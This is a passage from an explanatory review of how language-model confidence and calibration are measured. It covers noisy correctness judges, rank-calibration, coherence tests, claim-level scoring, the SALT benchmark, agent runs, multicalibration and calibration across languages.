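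The total is 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.74.

This calculation assumes equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Santilli and colleagues derived a version without that assumption. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1).

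The difference is large on easy questions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and random errors flip 10% of the marks. Of the 82 answers marked correct, 81 really are, so a is 0.99. Of the 18 marked wrong, 9 are actually correct, so b is 0.5. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.65. Such easy tests are common. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments, the instruction-tuned models correctly answered 92 to 96% of the questions in SQuAD, a reading test.

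Random errors shrink every measure's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough questions the ranking stays the same. The best measures lose the most points, because they start furthest from 0.5.

Calibration error is more sensitive to wrong marks. If 10% of marks are flipped, answers that are correct 95% of the time appear correct only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model then looks overconfident by 9 points on these answers. On answers that are correct 20% of the time, it looks underconfident by 6 points.

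### Errors that favor one measure

Systematic errors are worse because they can raise one measure's score and lower another's. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each kind are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a confidence measure that only ranks short answers above long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the correctness function marks 10 of the 25 correct long answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. Short answers then make up 25 of the 40 answers marked correct and 25 of the 60 marked wrong. The measure's AUROC rises to 0.60, while that of a measure that ranks long answers above short ones falls to 0.40.

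The function made mistakes on 10% of the answers, as in the random case, but random mistakes would have left both measures at 0.5. Adding more questions would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Santilli and colleagues found this bias when they tested eight confidence measures on four models and four question sets. Longer answers had lower ROUGE-L scores, and the rank correlation between length and the marks produced by a cut-off of 0.1 was −0.7. Longer answers also had lower probability, with a correlation of −0.9. ROUGE-L therefore tends to mark wrong the same answers that get low confidence when probability is the measure, even when those answers are correct. The judge's marks had about zero correlation with length.

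The problem is clearest with length, which by itself was a competitive confidence measure under the word-overlap and embedding functions but ranked last under the judge and AlignScore.

Length is the easiest shared bias to find, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could have a similar effect, since they may lower both an answer's probability and its overlap with the reference. They also warn against using the same language model to produce confidence scores and to judge answers. A model that wrongly identifies Sydney as the capital of Australia may give that answer high confidence and then, as judge, mark it correct even though the reference answer is Canberra. The evaluation would then count the mistake as evidence that the confidence scores are good.

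Length may not explain why answer probability performed so well in Ilia and Aziz's comparison, because in two of the three combinations the best-performing measure was adjusted for length. Some other feature of the answers may have affected both the marks and the probabilities.

### Several judges or an exact check

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges, with different models and instructions, to reduce the dependence on any one. The evaluator computes each measure's AUROC under each judge, then averages the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate was as high as 0.04, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.08. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Judging all their experiments cost only about $40 in computing.

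The halving is weaker evidence than it seems. They estimated it by drawing judges at random, with replacement, from a pool of 14 runs, and the average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one draw. The exercise measures how much the result depends on the choice of judge. Averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share, such as accepting a fluent wrong answer, and only a comparison with human marks can reveal such an error.

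Another remedy is to choose tasks with an exact check. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with constraints that software can verify. This removes the variation that comes from choosing a cut-off or a judge. The same program always gets the same mark, although the tests can still miss a bug.

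COLLIE's constraints can be checked exactly, so it also provided a test of the judges. Most judges ranked the confidence measures quite differently from the exact check, and only the largest models with adapted instructions came close. The judges compared each text with a reference, but two texts can satisfy the same constraints and have nothing else in common. A judge that works well on trivia can therefore fail on another task.

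Exact checks only show how well confidence measures work on tasks that have such checks. In the same experiments, different confidence measures did best on code, constrained writing and factual questions, so a ranking based on programming problems is weak evidence of which measure to trust for history questions.

### Rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues remove the cut-off instead. They also address the problem that many uncertainty measures are not probabilities. For example, the entropy of a model's answers can exceed 100, so an evaluator cannot compare it with the share of correct answers.

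Their alternative, rank-calibration, requires only that answers with lower uncertainty be better on average. To measure it, the evaluator sorts the answers by uncertainty into equal-sized bins and averages the correctness scores in each. These scores can be raw ROUGE-L values, with no cut-off. The evaluator then ranks the bins twice, from least to most uncertain and from best to worst average score, and rescales the ranks to run from 0 to 1. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average difference between a bin's two ranks.

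Suppose five bins, in order of rising uncertainty, have average scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The second and third bins are in the wrong order, so each is one place off, which is 0.25 of the distance from first place to last. The other three are in the right place, so the RCE is (0.25 + 0.25)/5 = 0.10.

Huang and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, a perfectly rank-calibrated measure can always be converted into a calibrated confidence without changing the order of the answers. Before this conversion, the numbers may not be valid as probabilities, since halving every confidence changes neither RCE nor AUROC. They also prove that a measure can have any combination of RCE and ECE values above 0 and up to 0.5, so a low value of one does not imply a low value of the other. By the formal definition, even a constant confidence has an RCE of zero, because all the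 answers are tied.

Rank-calibration also depends on the correctness function. On SQuAD, Huang and colleagues tested a measure of how much a Llama 2 model's sampled answers differ. Its RCE was 0.07 with embedding similarity, 0.18 with ROUGE-L and 0.29 with METEOR, another word-overlap score. They did not compare any of these results with human marks. Rank-calibration is useful for comparing measures on different scales, but the evaluator still has to find a correctness function that works.

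### Testing confidence for coherence

Some tests check whether a model's confidences in related answers are coherent, meaning that they could all come from one set of probabilities. These tests don't need an answer key. If a model gives 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.8 to "Lyon" as the capital of France, at least one number must be wrong because the two add up to more than 1.

Matta and colleagues define three tests based on the rules of probability:

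- **Normalization:** The confidences in all the different answers to one question must add up to 1.
- **Conjunction:** For a question with two steps, confidence in the whole must equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step, given the right answer to the first.
- **Entailment:** Confidence in the whole question must not be higher than confidence in the second step alone, given the right answer to the first.

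Two further tests require confidence to stay the same when someone rewords the question or the answer. The conjunction and entailment tests still need some labels, because the evaluator supplies the correct answer to the first step.

Matta and colleagues applied the tests to the three confidence measures described earlier for their Qwen model. To measure agreement among samples, they used a language model to group the 16 answers by meaning.

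| Measure | Stated number | Probability of "True" | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Normalization: average distance of the sum from 1 | 5.06 | 4.13 | 0 |
| Conjunction: average difference from the product | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Agreement among samples was clearly the most useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its perfect normalization score is uninformative because shares of 16 answers always add up to 1. The stated numbers failed the normalization test badly. Their totals were about 5 away from 1 on average, as they would be if a model were certain of six different answers to the same question. They did well on conjunction only because nearly all of them were close to 1, and the product of two such numbers is also close to 1.

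In the entailment test, the model's confidence, measured by agreement among samples, was higher for the whole question than for its easier second step on 31.0% of questions. When the model stated its confidence as a number, the rate was only 4.9%, again because most of the numbers were near 1 and left little room for a difference. In five other models, the rate based on agreement among samples was between 14% and 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points.

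The 31% probably overstates how often the model was incoherent. Suppose the question is which river flows through a painter's birthplace. The model wrongly assigns a high probability to the painter being born in Paris, so it answers "the Seine" with high confidence. When told that the painter was born in a small village, it assigns no river a high probability, so its confidence drops and this counts as a violation. But the model's probabilities were consistent, and its only mistake was about the birthplace.

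Chance also produces violations. Suppose a model gives the same main answer 80% of the time to both the whole question and the second step, which is coherent. With 16 samples of each, the whole question would still show higher agreement about 41% of the time by chance. Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise does not explain the violations, because differences between rewordings of a question grew when they took more samples. But that test compared rewordings, so it does not show how many entailment violations would remain with more samples. Mistakes in grouping the answers also add noise.

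Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured the noise by asking every question twice. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items, 100 of them from ChaosNLI. They asked whether a given label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what the noise could explain. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities as numbers and 0.293 when they were taken from its token probabilities. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities favored "no" for both the statement and its opposite.

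### Why coherence does not establish accuracy

A model can pass every coherence test and still be wrong. For example, it might give a probability of 0.99 that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 0.01 that Canberra is. These add up to 1, and the model may give the same numbers however the question is worded and draw other conclusions consistent with Sydney being the capital. Coherence tests compare the model's confidences only with one another, so they cannot detect a false belief that the model holds consistently. If the confidences are incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong, but the tests don't show which one.

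It is less clear how closely coherence and calibration are related in practice. Matta and colleagues conclude that reducing calibration error leaves violations of the probability rules unchanged, but one of their experiments is evidence against this. When they asked a small Llama model to reason step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.21 and its average conjunction error from 0.24 to 0.14. Its sensitivity to rewording hardly changed.

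*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) found that answers tend to be correct more often when a model's confidences are coherent. The method has the model generate alternatives to its answer and state its confidence in each candidate separately, then scales down the original confidence if the total is too high. This gave better calibration than asking about all the candidates at once, which lets the model make its numbers add up to 1 by simple arithmetic.

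## Long answers scored part by part

A judge can mark a short answer like "Paris" right or wrong, but a one-page biography usually contains both true and false statements. A confidence of 0.8 in the whole page could mean an 80% chance that everything on it is true, or that about 80% of its statements are true. If a biography makes 20 statements and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, then on average 95% of them will be true, but the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

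Evaluators therefore usually score long answers claim by claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats an answer as a set of separately checkable claims, such as "X was born in Y". The model gives each claim a confidence, and the evaluator checks the claim against an outside source and marks it 1 or 0. The evaluator then pools the claims from all the answers and computes ECE and AUROC as for short answers.

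Users who need one number for the whole text can combine the claim confidences. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses either the mean or the minimum. For claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.25, the mean is 0.75, which estimates the share of true claims. The minimum is 0.25, which shows that one claim is doubtful.

### Choices that change the score

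Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy can depend on how an evaluator divides the answer into claims. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is false, because her 1911 prize was for chemistry. Scored as one claim, the sentence has an accuracy of zero, so a confidence of 0.67 is far too high. An evaluator could also split it into three claims: that she won a Nobel Prize, that she won one in 1911, and that the 1911 prize was for physics. Two of the three are true, so a confidence of 0.67 in each claim matches their accuracy.

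Claims in one text also tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a model writes biographies containing 20 claims each. In one biography out of five, it describes a different person with the same name and every claim is false. In the others, every claim is true. A confidence of 0.8 in every claim is perfectly calibrated across all the claims, although no single biography is 80% true. A test with 100 such biographies has 2,000 claims but only 100 independent outcomes. An evaluator who treats the claims as independent will get margins of error about 4.5 times too narrow.

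Claim-level scores usually ignore omissions. A medical answer with five true statements that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction still scores 100% for accuracy. A model can also raise its accuracy by making vaguer claims.

Language models seem to make few errors when they split a long answer into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misstated the original text, and another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding sentences.

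Checking the claims involves more judgment. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counts as correct. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are supported, 12 are irrelevant or unverifiable, and 8 are false. Accuracy is 80%, but it rises to 91% if the evaluator drops the 12 irrelevant or unverifiable claims. A model with a mean confidence of 0.90 looks overconfident by 10 points in the first case and well calibrated in the second. The checking model can also have the same biases as a model that judges short answers.

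### SALT

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, ICML 2026) avoids both problems by using only tasks with one correct long answer. In its benchmark, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a program generates each problem along with its answer, and software compares every unit of the model's answer, such as one number in a matrix, with the correct one.

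| Task | What the model has to write | Problems | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The complement of a DNA sequence, swapping A with T and C with G | 300 | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | All variables whose truth value follows from given formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| Words collection | All words of one kind in a passage, such as colors, in order | 300 | 6,000 |
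| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |

The DNA task requires no knowledge of biology, yet on average only 37.8% of the units models wrote for it were correct, compared with 68.0% for code.

The software matches units by position. If the correct list is "red blue red green" and the model answers "red red green", its second and third words don't match, so only one of its three words counts as correct. An alignment method that allows gaps would accept all three. Amit and colleagues tried such a method and found higher accuracy, especially on the logic task. They kept strict matching for their main results because a correct number in the wrong place in a matrix is still a mistake.

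That reason is convincing for matrices but less so for lists of words. After skipping a word, a model can continue correctly and with justified confidence, but strict matching will mark most of the later words wrong. Even when the answer is known, the reference value depends on how the evaluator chooses to score it.

### Finding the wrong unit

Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence measures based on token probabilities gave better calibration and ranking than asking the models how confident they were. Calibration could worsen as an answer went on. When mean token probability was used as the confidence measure, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end.

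They calculated AUROC in two ways. The pooled version compares units from all answers, so a model can score well by being confident on easy problems and unsure on hard ones. The other version compares only units from the same answer, which is what a user looking for a mistake needs. For the smallest units, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7 on this second version, where 0.5 is chance.

Pooled AUROC was clearly higher for whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, than for single units. The difference was small for DNA and large for word lists. So a user might be able to tell which rows to recheck, but not which number in a row is wrong.

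Some of the advantage for lines could come from their length. The best measure for ranking was the total probability of a unit's tokens, which falls as a line gets longer, and a longer line also has more places for a mistake. Amit and colleagues suggest that strict matching and dependence between units may both contribute, but they do not claim to have a full explanation.

### How errors spread

When 15% of the earlier units in an answer were wrong, the next unit was correct about half the time. Strict matching exaggerates this pattern, because one skipped unit can make all the later ones count as wrong. Hard problems also produce many errors even when no error causes another.

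To test whether earlier mistakes cause later ones, Amit and colleagues edited earlier units in models' DNA answers and had the models rewrite a later unit. Each correct unit in this task depends only on the input, so a model can get a later unit right despite an earlier mistake. Replacing correct units with wrong ones still lowered the chance of a correct next unit by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting wrong units raised it by 12 points. The accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten units. The inserted mistakes were random, so models' own mistakes may have different effects.

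Token probabilities are poor at locating errors, perhaps partly because they measure how well a unit fits the text so far, including any mistakes in it. A wrong unit can therefore be a very likely continuation of a wrong answer.

### Reasoning and ranking

Amit and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions of the same size trained to reason before answering, and tested asking ordinary models to reason step by step. They report that reasoning improved accuracy by 78% and ECE by 61% in relative terms, but lowered AUROC by 23%. An appendix gives much smaller median changes for reasoning models, about 16% for ECE and 5% for AUROC. The changes are in the same direction, but the size of the AUROC loss is uncertain.

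In their statistical analysis, higher accuracy accounts for the whole improvement in calibration, and it probably also explains most of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam. Reasoning may remove the obvious mistakes and leave ones that are harder to detect, so the lower AUROC does not necessarily mean that reasoning models are worse at judging their own answers.

### From generated tasks to biographies

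There is limited evidence that SALT's results carry over to other tasks. Models that are accurate on SALT also tend to do well on established tests, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Amit and colleagues also checked whether the confidence measures that performed best on SALT did so on other tests. Agreement was fairly good with AIME, a mathematics competition (0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE, using whole lines), but weak with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Neither test requires models to write a long factual text.

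SALT's problems contain all the information a model needs, so a model errs by calculating wrongly or losing its place. In a biography, many mistakes come from not knowing a fact, and token probability is split among correct wordings, as in translation. The measures that did best on SALT may therefore do worse on biographies. Medical advice can also leave out needed information, and some of its errors are far more harmful than others. SALT is more useful for studying how errors and confidence develop within an answer than for predicting how far a patient can trust one.

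### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference value that does not require splitting the text. A reader studies the text, then assigns a probability to each possible answer to a related question. For example, a doctor might read a generated case note and put the chance of one diagnosis at 60%. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if answers given a 60% chance are correct 60% of the time.

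One of their generated biographies, of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, includes the sentence "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland." It is unclear how many claims this makes or what confidence each should get. But a reader asked where Byrne was born can divide the probability between the two countries.

Band and colleagues trained the small model Llama 2 7B in two stages:

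1. The model wrote several paragraphs on each topic. Another model summarized them, basing the confidence in each claim on how many paragraphs contained it, and Llama learned to write such summaries.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded Llama's texts according to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer. Leaving out the answer earned a poor reward, so this method also penalizes omissions.

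Human readers then used the texts to answer trivia questions. Their forecasts had an ECE of 0.116, compared with 0.404 when the texts came from a version trained only for factual accuracy. Accuracy was about 60% both times. The ECE of 0.404 is exactly the share of wrong answers, as it would be if readers treated every statement as certain, so the comparison shows the benefit of expressing any doubt at all.

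The method also helped with biographies, a task Band and colleagues had not trained the model on. They scored each claim against Wikipedia. ECE was 0.266, compared with 0.601 for the version trained for accuracy, and 47% of claims were correct, compared with 40%. They attribute higher accuracy in their models partly to less precise claims. GPT-4, which was not asked to express doubt, had a similar ECE of 0.282, but 72% of its claims were correct, so its biographies were probably more useful.

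Readers in the trivia test had an easier task than readers usually do, because Band and colleagues told them to ignore what they already knew, and many of the texts gave explicit percentages they could copy. A doctor would combine the text with medical knowledge, and two doctors might understand "fairly sure" differently, so the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

### Confidence during an agent's run

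Language models also work as agents, which complete tasks in many steps, such as searching for documents or operating software. The outcome gives a clearer reference value than a page of text does, because the task either succeeds or fails. However, calibrated confidence in each step does not ensure calibrated confidence in the whole task.

Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that multiplying calibrated confidences in each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole run. Suppose an agent's two steps both succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the run can never succeed.

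They therefore asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole run would succeed, and compared each estimate with the outcome. HotpotQA requires an agent to look up facts to answer a question, usually in about three steps. ALFWorld sets tasks in a simulated household, with up to 50 steps. The table shows mean confidence minus the success rate, so positive values mean overconfidence.

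| Task | Model | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-32B | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, although the late Gemini figure comes from only 13 observations. This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so most of the runs still going are failing. An agent that never changed its forecast would become overconfident for this reason alone. Pooling all the steps hides the problem. Recalibrating the first Qwen model on pooled steps cut its overall error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left its late overconfidence almost unchanged.

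On ALFWorld, the step number alone predicted success better than the agents did. Its AUROC was 0.76 for the Qwen runs and 0.77 for the Llama runs, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the agents' forecasts. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance, so its runs were more likely to fail when it was more confident. On HotpotQA, where runs are short and similar in length, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did.

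Errors clustered in these runs, as they did in SALT. Lin and colleagues counted an ALFWorld step as correct if it did not lengthen an expert planning program's route to the goal. Multiplying the Qwen model's average accuracies at each step gives a 49% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but the actual rate was 62%. The strength of the clustering depended on how the researchers defined a correct step, much as claim-level results depend on how evaluators split a text.

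In ALFWorld runs with at least one error, the first error came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Each agent's confidence in that action averaged about 0.85. The agents later recovered in about 60% of these runs, but only 10% of the Qwen runs and 8% of the Llama runs succeeded, because recovering used up too many of the 50 steps.

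## Confidence that is right overall and wrong within groups

Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.8 for every answer. It gets 90% of questions right in group A, which makes up 80% of the questions, and 40% right in group B, which makes up the rest. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so the ECE is zero. But the model is underconfident by 10 points in group A and overconfident by 40 points in group B. The errors cancel because group A is four times as large as group B.

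Someone who asks only group B questions sees a confidence of 0.8 each time but gets a wrong answer 60% of the time. Group B could be questions in one language, on one school subject or about one kind of person. The intervals around translation scores had the same flaw, with 90% coverage overall but lower coverage for some language pairs.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration as a stricter standard. An evaluator first chooses a collection of subgroups, which may overlap. The model is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every subgroup S in the collection and every confidence value v,

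|average of (confidence − true probability) over the members of S with confidence v| ≤ α.

The definition lets the evaluator leave out a share α of each subgroup, so a few rare confidence values do not decide the result. In the example, the gap is 0.1 for group A and 0.4 for group B, so the model fails for any small α. As with ordinary calibration, the evaluator estimates the average true probability over many inputs from the share of correct answers.

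A weaker condition requires mean confidence to match accuracy in each subgroup. Suppose every answer in a subgroup has a 50% chance of being correct, and a model gives half of them a confidence of 1 and the rest a confidence of 0. Its mean confidence of 0.5 matches the accuracy even though every individual value is wrong. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires confidence to match accuracy at each confidence value within the subgroup.

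Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated model from labeled examples:

1. Start with a confidence of 0.5 for every input. Studies of language models usually start from the model's own confidence instead.
2. Within each subgroup, sort the inputs into bins of similar confidence and skip bins that hold too few.
3. In each remaining bin, compare mean confidence with the share of correct answers.
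4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift every confidence in the bin by the difference, keeping all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no bin needs a correction, then give all inputs in the same confidence bin their average confidence.

One round of corrections is enough if subgroups don't overlap, but if they do, a correction for one can make calibration worse in another. Suppose a model always reports 0.70 confidence, and its questions are split equally among four types with the accuracies in the table's first row. The subgroups to calibrate are medical questions, non-English questions and all questions together.

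| Correction | English, other | English, medical | Non-English, other | Non-English, medical | Mean squared distance from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Accuracy) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | |
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.0200 |
| Medical at 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.0150 |
| Non-English at 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.0125 |
| Medical at 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
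| All at 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.0067 |
| Medical at 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.0056 |
| Non-English at 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.0044 |
| All at 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first correction makes the confidence for English medical questions worse, and the third repairs it. The algorithm must eventually stop because each correction reduces the squared distance from the true probabilities, shown in the last column, by at least a fixed amount, and that distance cannot fall below zero.

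Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any model can be converted into a multicalibrated one whose expected squared error is higher by less than 6α.

These guarantees depend on good estimates of the accuracy in each bin. Each correction changes the bins, so the algorithm repeatedly reuses the same labeled examples and can fit chance patterns in them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with methods from differential privacy, which restrict how much any one example can influence the result.

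### Correcting language models

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the idea to question answering. They point out that a calibrated model can be systematically overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. Because the questions had no subgroup labels, they clustered questions with similar wording and meaning. They also formed subgroups by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it needs high-school knowledge.

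The experiments covered four models with up to 13 billion parameters and six question sets. The initial confidence was the probability a model assigned to "True" when judging an answer. The table shows results for MMLU. The squared gap is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy across bins, calculated within each of 16 topics and then averaged over the topics. The corrections did not use these topics directly. The subgroups came from the yes-or-no questions for the squared gaps and from clustering for the Brier scores.

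| Correction | Uses subgroups | Squared gap within topics | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.091 | 0.305 |
| Replacing each confidence with its bin's accuracy | No | 0.032 | 0.230 |
| Rescaling all confidences with one formula | No | 0.027 | 0.228 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | Yes | 0.041 | 0.252 |
| Modified multicalibration algorithm | Yes | 0.023 | 0.225 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration. The original multicalibration algorithm did worse than both methods that ignore subgroups, because it overfitted bins with few examples. Detommaso and colleagues modified it to correct larger sets of answers, such as all those in a subgroup with confidence below 0.6, and to stop when the Brier score on separate data no longer improved. This version did best, but only slightly better than simple rescaling.

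Subgroups mattered much more in Liu and Wu's *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024). They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people named in the short answers to a set of real Google queries or in the accompanying Wikipedia articles. Each claim in a biography received a confidence and a true-or-false label. They grouped the people by five attributes from Wikidata, a public database: sex or gender, region of nationality, whether the person plays professional sport, whether the film database IMDb lists them, and how many properties Wikidata records about them. Grouping by single attributes and by pairs of attributes gave 77 subgroups.

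The table shows the typical gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published squared error. Both corrections fit a logistic regression to the confidences, and the second also includes subgroup membership.

| Source of confidence | Claims | No correction | Correction without subgroups | Correction with subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
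| Agreement among samples | All | 57 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| | Worst subgroup | 65 | 24 | 8 |
| Probability of "True" | All | 34 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| | Worst subgroup | 45 | 25 | 8 |
| Stated confidence | All | 13 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| | Worst subgroup | 26 | 26 | 9 |

For stated confidence, the ordinary correction cut the overall gap from 13 points to about 1 but did not reduce it in the worst subgroup. An evaluator who looked only at the overall figure would have thought the problem was solved.

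When confidence came from agreement among samples, the worst subgroups all consisted of people with few Wikidata properties. After the ordinary correction, the gap was about 16 points for women with few properties but only 3 for women not listed on IMDb. The amount of information about a person therefore seems to matter more than gender, and a test that grouped people only by gender could easily have missed this.

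Liu and Wu also tried to select claims from each biography so that, for 90% of biographies, every selected claim would be true. Including subgroups improved this coverage within subgroups, but less than it improved calibration. It did not help on a smaller set of 683 people, probably because each biography counts as only one example in this task and few subgroups had enough biographies.

### Errors hidden inside a topic

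Even within a single exam topic, overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied the written reasoning that Qwen3-8B produces before it answers. They first multicalibrated the model's confidence by topic. Among 87 answers on computer security with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, mean confidence was 0.76 and accuracy was 0.75, so the model looked well calibrated.

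Another language model then read the reasoning and noted whether it presented at least two answers as plausible. When it did, only 50% of the answers were correct. The other 53 answers had almost the same mean confidence, but 91% were correct. This example was chosen to illustrate the effect and the samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Fedorova and colleagues formed ten subgroups from such traits, including whether the reasoning contained expressions of uncertainty, self-corrections or checks of a step. Adding these subgroups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15% on all four question sets they tried. Calibration within topics stayed about the same, so the gain came mainly from better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

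They distinguish two reasons for including a subgroup. The first is obligation, since a medical service may owe its users calibrated confidence on medical questions whether or not that improves the average score. The second is that a subgroup can reveal errors that grouping by topic hides. Answers whose reasoning contains a self-correction can do this, even though nobody is owed calibration on them. Traits of the written reasoning are useful for this purpose if they correlate with errors in confidence, even if the reasoning does not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

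However, adding a subgroup can make the final predictor worse, as Fedorova and colleagues show with a constructed example. The algorithm makes the largest available correction first, and that correction can give the same confidence to inputs that should have different confidence levels.

Corrections can also fail on new questions. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of those in PopQA, a set of short-answer questions. A topic-based correction fitted on MMLU raised the Brier score on PopQA from 0.38 to 0.47, which is worse than no correction. One based only on reasoning traits lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.24, perhaps because doubt in written reasoning means much the same thing in both tests. A correction fitted on PopQA, using both topics and reasoning traits, reached 0.11.

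### Languages and dialects

Language is an obvious subgroup to examine because a system can detect it before answering. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU questions that people had translated from English into 14 other languages. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option.

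| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 5% | 23% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 9% | 26% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 12% | 14% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16% | 21% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 20% | 27% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 21% | 27% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 24% | 34% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Olmo3 | 29% | 27% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

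In English, seven of the eight models were better calibrated, and all eight were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Among those seven, Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages, had the smallest gap in ECE. Qwen2.5, trained on 29 languages, had a gap more than three times as large.

The direction of the error also differed between models. LLaMA3 was underconfident in the non-English languages taken together, while Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language, including English. A warning that language models are overconfident outside English would therefore mislead users of LLaMA3.

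In a single language, as in any other test, a model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is of little use. LLaMA3's ECE was 8% in Yoruba and 26% in German, but its confidence was much more useful in German. In Yoruba, its accuracy was 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

Part of the problem may be where in the model evaluators measure confidence. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and evaluators normally use the probabilities from the last one. Zhou and colleagues also calculated probabilities from earlier layers. Calibration was best at the last layer in English, but a few layers earlier in most other languages. They suggest that training dominated by English affects the last layer most strongly.

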